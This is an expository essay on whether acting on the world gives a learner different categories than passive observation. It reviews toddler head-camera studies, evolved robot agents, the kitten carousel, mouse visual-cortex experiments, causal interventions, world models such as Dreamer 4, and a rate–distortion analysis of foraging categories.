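Toddlers and their parents can see different things even when they play with the same toys in the same room. In *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning*, Bambach, Crandall and colleagues (2018) recorded 26 toddlers, aged 15 to 24 months, each playing with a parent and 24 toys. Everyone wore a head camera and an eye tracker. The researchers took the frames in which someone was looking at a toy, blurred the areas away from the point of gaze to imitate human peripheral vision, and cropped the frames around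 that point. They trained some neural networks on the toddlers' images and others on the parents', then tested all of them on separate photographs of each toy from 128 viewpoints.

The networks trained on toddlers' images recognised the toys much better at every crop size, partly because the toys looked bigger in those images. In most of the parents' images the toy filled less than a tenth of the field of view, while in many of the toddlers' images it filled more than a fifth. When Bambach and colleagues split a sample of toddler images in half by toy size, networks trained on the half with larger toys did better.

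The variety of the images also affected how well the networks learned. The toddlers' images of a toy included many similar views and some unusual ones, whereas the parents' images were more alike. Among equally large subsets of the toddlers' images, varied views trained better networks than similar views, but a random sample containing both did best. Bambach and colleagues suggest that similar views help a learner find what is typical of an object and unusual views help it generalise.

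Not all of this is due to how toddlers choose to act. Their arms are short, so the toys they hold are close to their eyes and look larger. The comparison is also an imperfect test of the images themselves. The toddlers contributed about a fifth more frames, and the test photographs were close-ups, which probably favoured networks trained on large views. The networks had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and they received the toy's name with each training image. Bambach and colleagues used the networks to measure what information the images contain, not to model how children learn.

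Newer work leaves labels out of the main stage of training and isolates eye movements. In *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2024) used recordings of 38 toddlers and their caregivers. They cropped the same footage to follow the toddler's actual gaze, to jump to random points, or to stay at the centre of the head camera's picture. Networks with random starting weights then learned to give similar internal states to images close together in time. After this training, the researchers froze the networks' weights and used labelled images to train a simple classifier on top.

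The classifier named 86.3% of the toys correctly when trained on images cropped around the toddlers' real gaze, 83.8% when the crop was fixed at the centre, and 73.6% when gaze was random. The small gain over the fixed crop understates what the toddlers' movements contributed, because the camera was on their heads. Even the fixed crop moved as they turned and showed whatever they lifted into view. On the other hand, the test images were views that people had looked at, so they resembled the real-gaze training images most closely.

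Yu and colleagues also trained networks on single recordings. Toddlers' recordings gave better results than adults', and the clearest difference in behaviour was that toddlers looked longer at objects they were holding. Someone who holds a toy often turns it, so a long look supplies many views in succession. This also explains why the networks trained on toddlers' recordings did best when training joined images up to 1.5 seconds apart. With adults' recordings, lengthening the interval at all made the networks worse, presumably because an adult's gaze had more often moved on to another object.

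An infant's abilities change quickly, and its sensory input changes with them. *The developing infant creates a curriculum for statistical learning* (Smith, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2018) argues that growing motor abilities give infants a series of different data sets in a particular order. Each set is also very uneven. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* (Smith and Slone, 2017) points out that toddlers see a few things again and again, whereas designers of image collections usually try to include many examples of everything.

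### Networks trained on one child's recordings

The SAYCam recordings cover far more of a child's life than fifteen minutes with 24 toys, with hundreds of hours of head-camera video from three children aged 6 to 31 months. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained general-purpose networks on each child's video without labels. They then tested the networks on nine tasks, such as recognising objects and places, with a small amount of labelled training for each task.

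A network trained on about 200 hours of video from one child reached 70% of the performance of the same design trained on all of ImageNet, while an untrained network reached 19%. Pictures of dogs, birds, vehicles and food tended to form separate groups in the trained network's internal states, although it was trained without category labels. However, it relied more on backgrounds than the ImageNet network did. Orhan and Lake suspect that a learner has to see objects against many backgrounds before it can separate the two, and one child's home offers few.

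These results also limit the claim that toddlers' views are especially good training data. A network trained on 200 hours of head-camera video from adults scored 66%, within the range for the three children. One trained on 200 hours of short YouTube clips, which aren't linked by any one person's movements, scored 75%. The margins of error are seven or eight points, so the three kinds of video did about equally well. Toddlers' views may therefore be particularly good for learning the toys that toddlers handle, which is what Bambach and Yu tested, but not much better for learning about the visual world in general.

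Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on the same kind of recording with speech included, using 61 hours from one child aged 6 to 25 months. According to Scientific American, one part of the network encoded images and another encoded text, and training brought the two into a common space. The network learned to match many everyday words to what they refer to, and it could apply them to new pictures. The child's actions probably influenced the words as well as the images, since adults often name what a child is holding.

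None of these networks moved a camera or handled a toy. They learned passively from data that a child's movements had selected.

### Moving until the difference shows

Two objects may produce the same reading in a robot's sensors, although the robot should approach one and avoid the other. In *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity*, van Dartel, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues call this perceptual ambiguity. An agent without a memory can sometimes resolve it by moving. The agent must respond to the same reading in the same way, but that response may take it to a position where the readings differ, and it can then respond correctly.

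Movement can also help when the readings contain enough information but hide it. Pfeifer and Scheier (1998), in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents*, illustrate the difficulty with an example from Clark and Thornton:

| First reading | Second reading | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | no |
| 3 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

Neither reading predicts the category well by itself. When the first is 1, for example, half the cases belong to the category. But the two readings differ by exactly 1 in every member of the category and in no other case. The problem is therefore easy for a learner that computes the difference but hard for one that looks for direct links between single readings and the category. Pfeifer and Scheier argue that an agent can often avoid such computations by moving so that its sensors deliver simpler data.

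In a 1996 experiment by Stefano Nolfi, a small wheeled robot had to tell cylinders from walls using infrared sensors. Nolfi recorded the sensors' readings at 180 angles and 20 distances from each object and trained networks to classify each reading on its own. The best networks got only 35% right. Guessing would get about half right under ordinary scoring, so the test presumably counted unclear answers as wrong. Many of the positions were also out of the sensors' range.

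Nolfi then used an evolutionary algorithm to produce networks that drove the robot, repeatedly copying, with random changes, the networks that were best at keeping it close to the cylinder. After 100 generations, robots found the cylinder and hovered in front of it, moving slightly back and forth and from side to side. They kept to a narrow range of angles and distances, which included some positions where the static networks had failed. However, the tasks differed in that the static networks had to give an answer from every position, while the robot could leave any position where its readings were uninformative.

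The best-analysed agent of this kind is the one Beer (2003) examined in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*. It moves left and right along a line while circles and diamonds fall towards it, and it has to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. Its eye has seven rays spread over 30 degrees, and each ray measures the distance to any object it hits. The circles are 30 units wide and the diamonds about 42.

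A simplified calculation shows why moving helps. Suppose the rays fan out from one point, 5 degrees apart, and an object is centred 150 units straight ahead. Neighbouring rays are about 13 units apart at that distance, so the middle three meet the object whether it is a circle or a diamond. The readings for the two shapes differ a little in strength, but they would also differ if a circle were slightly closer. If the agent moves 6 units to one side, two rays meet the circle and four meet the diamond.

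Beer's evolved agent does something similar. It centres the object, scans back and forth across it, then either settles beneath it or moves well away. Each trial was scored by how close the agent ended up to a circle, or how far from a diamond, and the agent averaged 97% of the maximum over 10,000 random trials. Tests with other shapes showed that it relied mainly on width. It caught most objects narrower than about 33 units and avoided most wider ones, although it also caught some near 40 units.

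Beer also swapped circles and diamonds for each other while they were falling. The agent's final response could still change late in the trial, and its apparent commitment to catching or avoiding came and went as it scanned. The agent therefore reached its decision over the whole movement, rather than classifying the object first and then acting.

Pfeifer and Scheier built a robot that learned while operating instead of by evolution. It had to collect small cylinders, 1.5 centimetres across, and leave large ones, 4 centimetres across, which were too heavy to lift. Each successful pick-up reinforced the movements and readings that had led to it. From a single position, the infrared readings for the two sizes overlapped, because they depended on distance and angle as well as size. The researchers gave the robot simple reflexes that made it circle any object it met. Circling kept distance and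 angle nearly constant, so the remaining differences in the readings depended mostly on size.

The robot's turning speed then showed the object's size almost directly. A robot moving at speed v around a circle of radius R turns at a rate of v/R. Suppose it travels at 4 centimetres per second and its centre stays 3.5 centimetres from the object's surface. It circles a small cylinder at a radius of 4.25 centimetres, turning 54 degrees per second, and a large one at a radius of 5.5 centimetres, turning 42 degrees per second.

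By one statistical measure, the infrared readings varied along four independent dimensions when taken from randomly chosen static positions, two when the robot approached an object, and one when it circled an object. Circling helps because it removes variation due to distance and angle and keeps the variation due to size. Pfeifer and Scheier take the reduction in dimensions as the main benefit of coordinating sensing with movement, but a robot parked in front of a blank wall would also have very uniform input and would learn nothing about cylinders. The robot also learned from its own motor speeds, so better sensory input only partly explains its success.

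In 2002 Nolfi and Davide Marocco extended the approach to touch with a simulated jointed arm that had to tell balls from cubes. Its touch sensors were very coarse, but it could move to where the two shapes produced different readings. In other tasks, no available movement produces clearly different readings, so the agent has to combine ambiguous ones over time, which requires some form of memory.

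### What a passive learner can take from the recording

If movement matters only because it changes the input, a learner that never moves should benefit as much from a recording of that input as the learner that moved. The toddler studies support this, because Yu's networks learned more from real gaze than from random gaze even though they did not make the eye movements. The same reasoning applies to the virtual rodent whose recordings researchers have used to train other networks.

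Recordings can also make a passive learner look better than it is. By the end of one of Beer's trials, a caught circle fills the agent's view, while an avoided diamond has disappeared from it. A passive network could sort such recordings perfectly by checking whether the last frame is empty, which would use the agent's decision as a label and require learning nothing about shape. A fair test would have to stop each recording before the agent's response reveals the object's category.

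A passive learner may also learn the categories without learning how to get the views they depend on. A network trained on recordings of Beer's agent might classify new recordings of scanned objects very well. But it could fail if given a single still image, or control of a body it has never moved, because it has not learned to scan. Whether this counts as a difference in categories depends on the test. The agent and the network may have identical internal states for circles and diamonds when they receive the same scanned views, but if each has to find its own views, the agent will sort objects that the network can't.

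### The origin of the recording

Supporters of embodied cognition, who hold that thinking depends on the body and its interactions with its surroundings, can reply that the recording would not exist if something had not moved and looked. Pfeifer and Scheier make this point in terms of learning theory, where researchers usually take the distribution of the data as given and try to improve the algorithm. By circling, their robot instead produced a distribution that was easy to learn from, so a simple learning rule was enough.

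This is a good objection to any theory that treats sensory statistics as a property of the environment alone. The two foragers live in the same landscape, but what they sense also depends on where they go. Similarly, an account of how children learn to recognise cups is incomplete if it starts from a set of cup images and leaves out how children turn the cups to get those views.

But the reply is only about where the data came from, so it doesn't show that two learners with the same input and the same learning rule would form different categories. The movements also don't have to be the learner's own. Orhan and Lake's networks learned from other people's movements, and a turntable with a fixed camera could supply many views of a cup.

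Outside the laboratory, the learner is usually also the actor, which creates a feedback loop that a fixed recording lacks. What a forager has learned affects where it goes next, and therefore what it can learn afterwards. If two bad red mushrooms teach it to avoid red ones, it may never find out that most of them are edible, because it no longer tastes them. A passive learner trained on the forager's recording would have the same gap. A researcher could fill the passive learner's gap by adding recordings from a bolder forager, but the first forager would have to start tasting red mushrooms again to fill its own.

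## What a learner gains from knowing its own movements

Knowing its own movements (the signal route) helps a learner most when the images alone have more than one possible explanation. For example, an image can shift because the eye moved or because an object did.

Suppose an object's image shifts across the visual field by i degrees. If w is the object's own movement and e is the eye's, all in degrees to the right, then

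i = w − e.

If a creature orders its eye to turn 5 degrees right and the image then shifts 5 degrees left (i = −5), the creature can put e = 5 into the equation and get w = 0. In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that nervous systems do something similar. In their model, the brain keeps a copy of each motor command and compares the sensations that follow with those the command should produce.

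A passive observer can often guess whether it moved or the scene did, because if the whole scene shifts at once, the eye has probably moved. The guess fails for a passenger in a stationary train when the train alongside pulls out and fills the window. According to Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987), many theorists since Hermann von Helmholtz have thought that infants need extensive learning to tell the two kinds of shift apart. Kellman and colleagues found that sixteen-week-olds could already tell them apart while sitting in a chair that an experimenter moved. Since the infants didn't control the chair, they presumably relied on their balance organs or on visual cues. A learner can therefore know about its movements without having initiated them.

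### Carried kittens

The most famous experiment on this question is the kitten carousel that Richard Held and Alan Hein described in 1963. They kept most of their kittens in darkness until one member of each pair was strong enough to pull the other, at eight to twelve weeks. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a drum with vertical stripes on the wall, and the rest of the day in the dark with their mothers and littermates. In the drum, one kitten walked in a harness, and bars and chains passed its movements to a small gondola that carried the other kitten. Both kittens therefore saw the stripes move in much the same way, but only one produced the movement by walking.

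Held and Hein tested how the kittens used their eyes to guide their movements. A normal kitten stretches out its paws when someone lowers it towards a table and blinks at an approaching object. On the visual cliff, a kitten stands on a bridge across a sheet of glass, with a patterned surface just under the glass on one side and far below it on the other. The kittens that had walked blinked, reached for the table and always stepped down on the shallow side. The carried kittens did not blink or reach, and stepped down on either side about equally often. Their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects, so they were not blind. After two days of running free in a lit room, the carried kittens passed the tests too.

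Held and Hein concluded that the kittens needed to see the consequences of their own movements. *Rediscovering Richard Held*, a review of this research, describes a 1970 follow-up in which kittens walked with one eye open and rode with only the other open. They later passed the cliff test with the eye that had been open while they walked and failed it with the other. Weak legs or a general fear of moving can't easily explain this difference, because either would have affected the same kitten in both tests.

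Other explanations are harder to rule out. The two kittens' visual input was only roughly the same, because the carried one could move its head and eyes and look at different things from the walking one. It may also have been bored. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues gave passive kittens something to attend to. Some could make their cart move by lifting their heads, while others sat in a stationary cart and watched toy cars race round a track. Both groups did well on the visual cliff, although neither had walked in the light. Kittens with similar exposure but less to interest them did poorly. Walk's group concluded that attention mattered rather than walking. But as *Rediscovering Richard Held* points out, the kittens that watched the cars moved their heads a great deal. They could have learned about depth from how the view changed with those movements.

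The tests also measured visually guided behaviour, so a kitten could fail them even if it saw the drop clearly. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, suggest that both kittens may have had the same visual experience, but that the carried one had not yet learned which movements should go with it. The recovery within two days is consistent with this explanation, but also with a rapid change in vision itself. The carousel experiment is therefore good evidence that experience of moving helps to connect sight with movement, but weak evidence that the carried kittens grouped what they saw differently.

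A 2003 experiment by Mark Wexler bears more directly on perception. He showed people patterns of visual motion that were consistent with more than one spatial arrangement, and varied how they moved while they watched. Some moved their heads voluntarily, some were passengers in a movement that the experimenter controlled, and some propelled a wheelchair with their hands. People perceived the same pattern differently in these conditions. Because the wheelchair group had also moved voluntarily, Wexler concluded that the details of the motor command mattered as well as the intention to move. However, his participants were adults with a lifetime of experience, so the result shows how people use information about movement but not how they acquired the ability.

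### The same images with and without control

Virtual reality can match visual input much more closely than a gondola can. Attinger (2018), in *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex*, reports an experiment that he, Bo Wang and Georg Keller had published the year before. They raised mice in darkness except during six two-hour training sessions, which began when the mice were 32 days old. In these sessions, pairs of mice ran on balls with their heads fixed, each surrounded by a screen that showed a striped corridor. When the coupled mouse ran, the corridor moved past identically on both screens. The uncoupled mouse could also run as much as it liked, but its running had no effect on what it saw.

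The researchers then recorded from more than 2,000 excitatory neurons in the primary visual cortex of each group of nine mice. This time every mouse controlled its own corridor, but the corridor sometimes froze for one second while the mouse was running. In the coupled mice, 38% of the neurons responded to the freeze, compared with 20% in the uncoupled mice. The researchers later replayed the film, including the freezes, and looked at moments when the mice were standing still. The coupled mice's neurons showed no response on average, although the picture had stopped in the same way. The uncoupled mice's neurons responded about as much as before.

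So in coupled mice many neurons distinguished a stop that contradicted the mouse's running from one that didn't, while in uncoupled mice they responded mainly to the stop itself. Attinger explains the difference with a subtraction. Running excites a neuron in proportion to the visual motion it should produce, and the actual visual motion inhibits it:

response = expected motion − actual motion.

If a mouse runs at a speed that should produce 10 units of visual motion and the corridor moves by 10, the response is 0. If the corridor freezes while the mouse runs, the response is 10. If the mouse stands still in front of a frozen corridor, the response is 0. In the coupled mice, neurons excited by running tended to be inhibited by visual motion. The uncoupled mice did not show this pairing, even though their neurons responded normally to the onset of running and of visual motion. However, a simulated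 neuron with both inputs explained only about 6% of the variation in a real neuron's activity, on average, compared with 2% for vision alone and 3% for running alone.

The uncoupled mice recovered after living in normal light for some days. Widmer and colleagues (2022), from the same laboratory, summarise the earlier work as showing that mismatch responses are absent in mice without coupled experience and emerge after the first normal coupling. "Absent" is a little strong, since a fifth of the neurons responded, but the part of the response that depended on running was largely missing.

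Other researchers dispute whether these neurons compute a prediction. In *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex* (2023), Muzzu and Saleem point out that the usual comparison is between a running mouse and a stationary one. Running might just amplify a neuron's response to certain visual features. If a freeze produces a response of 2 at rest and running triples it, the response will be 6 without any prediction. They found stronger responses to such disturbances in running mice even when the mice had no control over the film. This is a serious objection to the subtraction model, but it does not explain the effect of rearing, since the uncoupled mice ran too and running barely changed their response. Pairing movement with vision had somehow altered how neurons responded to the same images.

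Froese and Ortiz-Garin raise a different problem. Besides lacking control, the uncoupled mouse had no reliable relation between its movement and what it saw, since it ran while the corridor stood still and stood still while the corridor moved. The experiment therefore can't show whether a mouse has to cause the visual changes itself. A mouse that someone moved in step with the film might have developed normally.

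The result does not require a reward, either. *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity* describes a model of cortex whose upper layer learns to predict the coming visual motion from inputs that include running speed, while a deeper layer represents the actual motion. When the visual motion stopped during running, the upper layer kept predicting it, and the resulting error resembled the responses in mice. A predictive learner can thus reproduce the effect if it receives running speed as one more input.

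### Shapes that children have moved

Two-year-olds in Smith (2005), *Action Alters Shape Categories*, had to decide which things belonged together, unlike the kittens and mice. Linda Smith showed each child a rounded foam object, 6 centimetres wide and 6 high, and called it "a wug". Each child moved the wug back and forth three times, some up and down along a painted tree and others from side to side along painted grass. Smith then put the wug away and showed the children pairs of new objects, one stretched upwards and the other stretched sideways by the same amount. She asked which object in each pair was the wug.

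Children who had moved the wug vertically mostly chose the tall object, and those who had moved it horizontally mostly chose the wide one. Other children only watched while Smith's experimenter made the same movements. Their choices did not differ from chance or from those of children who had seen the wug standing still. Many of the watchers consistently preferred either tall or wide objects, but their preference was unrelated to the movement they had seen.

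Smith got the same pattern when she asked about one object at a time, so that a child could accept or reject both kinds. She also repeated the experiment with a bar that had a bump at each end, one larger than the other. Children who had held both bumps and rotated the bar preferred more symmetrical versions of it. Those who had held it by the smaller bump and pushed it back and forth were more willing to accept lopsided versions. As before, which movement children watched made no difference to their choices, although the children who watched generally preferred symmetry.

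These are the most direct results so far, because the outcome was how children grouped objects, and the same visible movement affected the grouping only if the child had carried it out. But the children who moved the wug also felt it in their hands and felt their arms move, so their sensory input differed too. They may also have looked at it more closely. Smith mentions this possibility and considers it too early to rule out an effect of visual motion. A condition in which an adult guided the child's hand would have helped, because the child would have felt the movement without planning it.

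The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. In the test with pairs, each movement group had only 12 children, and the reported statistic implies a gap of about three standard deviations between the groups. Few manipulations have an effect that large on toddlers, particularly after less than a minute of play. An independent replication would make the result much more convincing. The experiment tested children immediately after they moved the object, so it doesn't show that they would still group the shapes that way a week later.

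Touch explains more of the result in another experiment with young children. Perry (2015), in *To have and to hold*, describes how she and her colleagues gave sixteen-month-olds unfamiliar soft substances with made-up names. Infants who sat in a highchair touched the substances more messily than those at a table, and the messier infants were more likely to apply a name to other samples of the same material. Infants who did not touch the substances did not do this. Perry notes that milk and glue look much alike but feel different. Touching the substances therefore gave infants better information about them, so action helped by improving the sensory input.

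Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to give active and passive participants the same sensory input. They seated 35 pairs of blindfolded adults on opposite sides of a box, with each person's hand on a device that turned the distance to an object into vibration. A bar joined the two devices, so when the active participant slid one, the other moved the same way and vibrated in the same pattern. Both participants had to judge which of two objects was wider. One was 5 centimetres wide and the other was 8. The researchers found no evidence that the active participants did better than the passive ones.

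The passive participants could feel where their hands were going, so they had most of the information about the movement even though they had not chosen it. The result suggests that knowing the movement helps and that initiating it adds little, at least for a slow slide in a straight line. The evidence is weak, however, because several participants said afterwards they had used strategies that did not depend on perceiving space.

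### How movements reveal space

The mathematical results show more clearly what information a learner gets from its movements. In 2003 David Philipona, Kevin O'Regan and Jean-Pierre Nadal asked whether a creature could discover that it lives in space if its brain received only unlabelled inputs and sent out unlabelled commands. It would not know which inputs came from an eye and which from a joint, or what any command did.

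Their procedure begins by sorting the inputs. An input that never changes while the commands stay constant must depend on the body alone, like a sensor that measures the angle of a joint. The remaining inputs also depend on the environment. The creature then counts in how many independent ways these remaining inputs can change. Let p be the number when only the body moves, q the number when only the environment changes, and b the number when both can change. Some changes in sensation can come from either source, and adding p and q counts them twice. The number of shared changes is therefore

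d = p + q − b.

For example, suppose an eye can slide along a rail, opposite a lamp that can slide along a parallel rail and change brightness. The eye's readings depend on the lamp's position relative to the eye and on its brightness. Moving the eye changes the readings in one way, so p = 1. The lamp can move or change brightness, so q = 2. When both the eye and the lamp can change, the readings still depend only on relative position and brightness, so b = 2. This gives d = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, and the creature has found that its space has one dimension.

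The creature can now also tell changes of place from changes in the lamp itself. If the lamp slides to the right, the creature can restore its earlier sensation by sliding after it, but if the lamp dims, no movement along the rail will do so. Changes of place are the ones that a movement can undo, an idea the mathematician Henri Poincaré had put forward a century earlier. A learner with only the readings would find that they vary in two ways but would have no basis for treating one as a change of place and the other as a change in the lamp.

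Philipona and colleagues applied the procedure to simulated creatures with arbitrary connections between sensors, motors and brain. Without any reward, the creatures could work out how many independent ways a rigid object can move in the space around them. In ordinary space this number is six, because an object can shift in three directions and rotate about three axes. The procedure requires that the creature know when its own commands are constant and that the environment sometimes be still.

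### Which button does what

Locatello and colleagues' theorem limits what a learner can recover from unlabelled images about the factors behind them. A related theorem concerns what actions do to those factors. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, start from the idea that a good representation should have separate parts, each of which changes only under its own kind of transformation. Moving an object to the left should change the part for horizontal position but not the part for colour. These transformations are symmetries, which can be combined and undone, so an action such as eating a mushroom is not a symmetry because the forager can't undo it.

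Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove that a collection of still images can't determine how these transformations act. In their example, an agent can change its colour. In one world the colours cycle from red to green to blue and back to red, and in another they cycle from red to blue to green and back to red. Both worlds can produce exactly the same photographs, so no analysis of the photographs can tell them apart. The number of possible cycles grows quickly with more colours, to 6 for four colours and 24 for five.

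Caselles-Dupré and colleagues use "interaction" in their paper's title to mean training on transitions, each made up of an observation, an action and the next observation. The learner need not have chosen the actions, so recorded transitions meet the theorem's requirement.

The proof also leaves out an intermediate case, a film without a record of actions. Such a film can supply most of the structure, and a few labelled actions can supply the rest. Suppose the agent has one button for the next colour and another for the previous one, and presses both equally often. With four colours, the film shows which colours are neighbours, and so their order around the ring, but not which button moves in which direction. One labelled press then settles the direction for all four colours, provided that each button always moves the same way round. With three colours, the film does not show the order, because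 every colour follows every other equally often.

Information about actions can also change which situations a learner represents as similar. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues used a flat world in which a disc could move left, right, up or down. When the disc left the picture on one side, it reappeared on the other. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. From still images, it learned to represent the disc's horizontal and vertical position with two numbers. This description is sensible, but it leaves out the connection between opposite edges.

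They then trained a network on transitions and required each action to have a simple linear effect on its internal state. This network used four numbers, two for each direction, so it could represent each position as a point on a circle. In a world ten steps wide, each step is 36 degrees. Positions 0 and 9 are nine steps apart in the first description, further than 0 and 5. On the circle, 0 and 9 are 36 degrees apart, while 0 and 5 are on opposite sides. The images were the same, but positions at opposite edges had become neighbours because a single action leads from one to the other. A network trained to predict the next frame of a film might have learned this too, since the film would show the disc jumping across, but the researchers did not make that comparison.

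### Pulling a lever and watching it move

Films also don't always show which of two events would change if someone changed the other, even when they show that the events go together. For example, a learner who watches a lever and a light for a long time can count how often each combination occurs, but may not learn whether moving the lever would change the light.

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
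| Lever down | 40% | 10% |
| Lever up | 10% | 40% |

Suppose a light is on 80% of the time when a lever is down. The lever might operate the light through a faulty switch. Or the light might come on by itself half the time, and an attendant who is sometimes careless might lower the lever in response. Both explanations give the same frequency for each combination of lever position and light state, so a learner that only predicts which observations occur together has no reason to prefer either one.

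If the learner pulls the lever down itself, the two worlds differ. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(x) for setting a variable from outside, as opposed to finding it in that state:

| | Lever operates light | Attendant follows light |
|---|---|---|
| P(light on, given lever down) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(light on, given do(lever down)) | 0.8 | 0.5 |

When the learner pulls the lever, the attendant no longer affects the lever's position, so in the second world the light is on as often as it would have been anyway. In twenty pulls, the learner should see the light on about sixteen times in the first world and ten times in the second. It can then sort levers into those that control lights and those that only move along with them, even if the two kinds look identical.

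The order of events in a film sometimes shows whether one event causes another, without an intervention. If the light always comes on before the lever moves, the lever can't be the cause. But order is not always enough. Low air pressure makes a barometer fall before a storm and also causes the storm, so pushing the needle down won't bring one on.

### Learning from someone else's actions

A learner may not need to pull a lever itself to find out what it does if it has a recording of somebody else pulling it. If that person tossed a coin to decide when to pull, the recording is as good as the learner's own experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed that a passive learner can even learn how to experiment from recordings.

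In one of their tests, five variables affected each other through causal links that changed from one episode to the next. An expert program first changed the variables to test what each one did, then used the results to raise a target variable. The researchers trained a network to predict the expert's actions (behaviour cloning). The network never acted during training, but when they later let it act, it ran experiments and used the results to choose how to raise the target.

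The training recordings left out every case in which one particular variable affected another. The network was then tested on cases where this link was the one to use. It found the link by experiment and used it, so it had not simply memorised which variables to change. Someone had to act to produce the recordings, but the network was a separate system that learned the strategy from the recordings alone.

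Recorded actions are less useful if the actor had reasons that the recording doesn't contain. For example, if a dashboard light comes on whenever a driver brakes for pedestrians, a network that learns to copy the driver from video of the dashboard and the road may learn to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts the recorded braking very well. It will then fail to brake when it drives by itself. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described this problem in 2019 and showed that giving a copying network more information can make it drive worse. They also showed that a few interventions, such as letting candidate controllers act and seeing how well each does, can identify the right causes.

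The benefit of having information about movements depends more on the kind of data a learner gets than on who made the movements. A passive learner can use a record of actions if the actions were varied enough and did not depend too heavily on things it can't observe. An active learner can also test an uncertain link between an action and its effect at any time, whereas a learner with a fixed recording can check the link only if the recording already includes a suitable test.

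### Hours of video and hours of actions

Recent world models give an idea of how much action data a predictive learner needs. Video with a record of actions is scarce, so researchers have tried to get as far as possible with the plentiful video that has none. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, first learned from more than a million hours of internet video with no record of actions. It learned to predict its own internal representations of the missing parts of a video instead of their pixels.

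Meta's researchers then froze this part of the system and trained a second network to predict how the internal states would change when a robot arm moved. They used less than 62 hours of robot video with a record of the arm's movements, or about one hour for every 16,000 hours of plain video. The combined system controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. It chose the movement whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal. When a person supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, it successfully picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80% of attempts.

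The first network was frozen while the second learned what the arm's movements do, so this training could not change how the first represented cups, boxes and tables. The distinctions the robot needed for these tasks must already have been present in the internal states that came from watching. Action data might still have changed those states if the researchers had allowed them to adapt.

Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented in September 2025, allows a more direct test of how many labelled actions are enough. It is a world model of the video game Minecraft, trained on about 2,500 hours of human play with recorded keyboard and mouse actions. The researchers also trained versions on all the video but with the actions for only part of it, and measured how accurately each predicted the results of actions. With 100 hours of actions, the model reached 85%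 of the score of the model trained with all the actions on a measure of pixel error, and equalled it on a measure of visual structure. With only 10 hours, it reached 53% and 75% of those scores.

The model also applied what it learned about actions to new surroundings. In another test, it was trained with labelled actions only for the game's ordinary landscape, and with plain video for two other realms that look very different. It still reached roughly three quarters or more of the full model's scores in those realms. The ring of colours gives reason to expect this, because the plain video supplied the structure and a modest number of labelled actions connected it to the controls.

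Hafner and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an agent entirely inside the model, which predicted the consequences of the agent's actions. In the real game, the agent sometimes found diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, though in fewer than 1% of attempts. It had therefore learned to act from other players' recorded actions, without being able to check the model against the game during training.

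Some newer systems are designed to infer the actions from the video as well. They learn a small code that, combined with the current frame, makes the next frame predictable, and use it in place of the missing action. DreamDojo, a robot world model from early 2026, used such codes to learn from 44,000 hours of first-person video of people handling objects, and was then trained further with the recorded actions of particular robots.

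An inferred code can't always separate what the person did from what happened at the same time. If a draught opens a door as a hand reaches towards it, the code may include the door's movement. The equation i = w − e has the same ambiguity, and training with a robot's actual commands helps to resolve it by supplying a value for e.

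## Why goals can call for different categories than the input does

Real learners have limited memory, so they can't keep every difference they sense and decide later which ones matter. They have to treat some different things alike, and which differences they can ignore depends on what counts as a mistake. A learner that tries to reproduce what it sees may therefore form different categories from one that tries to find food, even if both see the same things.

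Winter (1998), in *Evolution, Categorization and Values*, describes categorisation as a trade-off between availability and predictive power. An available property is one that the sense organs pick up easily, such as the colour of a mushroom's cap. A property has predictive power if it indicates food, danger or something else that affects survival. The most available properties are often not the most predictive, and Winter argues that sensory stimulation can build up an animal's cognitive apparatus but provides no way to evaluate the resulting categories. Rate–distortion theory, a branch of information theory that goes back to Claude Shannon, describes this kind of trade-off mathematically.

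The rate is the number of bits a learner keeps about each thing it senses, and the distortion is the average error that results from keeping only those bits. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the rate–distortion function as the smallest number of bits that keeps the average error within a chosen limit. One can also put both quantities into a single sum and look for the categories that make it smallest:

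I(X;Z) + β E[d(X,Z)].

Here X is the thing sensed and Z is its category. I(X;Z) is the information the category carries about the thing, d is the error from knowing only the category, and E is the average. The weight β sets how many bits are worth using to reduce the error by one unit. Sparse coding has a similar structure, but Olshausen and Field always measured error in pixels. In rate–distortion theory, d can measure any kind of loss, including lost reward.

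### Four items and two categories

Suppose a forager meets four items equally often. Their values on some sensory scale, such as stem darkness, are 0, 1, 5 and 6. Items 0 and 5 are edible, and 1 and 6 are poisonous. The forager gains 1 point for eating an edible item, loses 1 point for eating a poisonous one, and gets 0 for refusing an item. It remembers only an item's category, so it must make the same choice for every item in that category.

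The table compares some ways to group the items. Squared error is the average squared distance between an item and the mean of its category. Payoff is the average payoff per item if the forager makes the best choice for each category.

| Categories | Information kept | Squared error | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 bits | 6.5 | 0 |
| {0, 1} and {5, 6} | 1 bit | 0.25 | 0 |
| {0, 5} and {1, 6} | 1 bit | 6.25 | 0.5 |
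| {0, 6} and {1, 5} | 1 bit | 6.5 | 0 |
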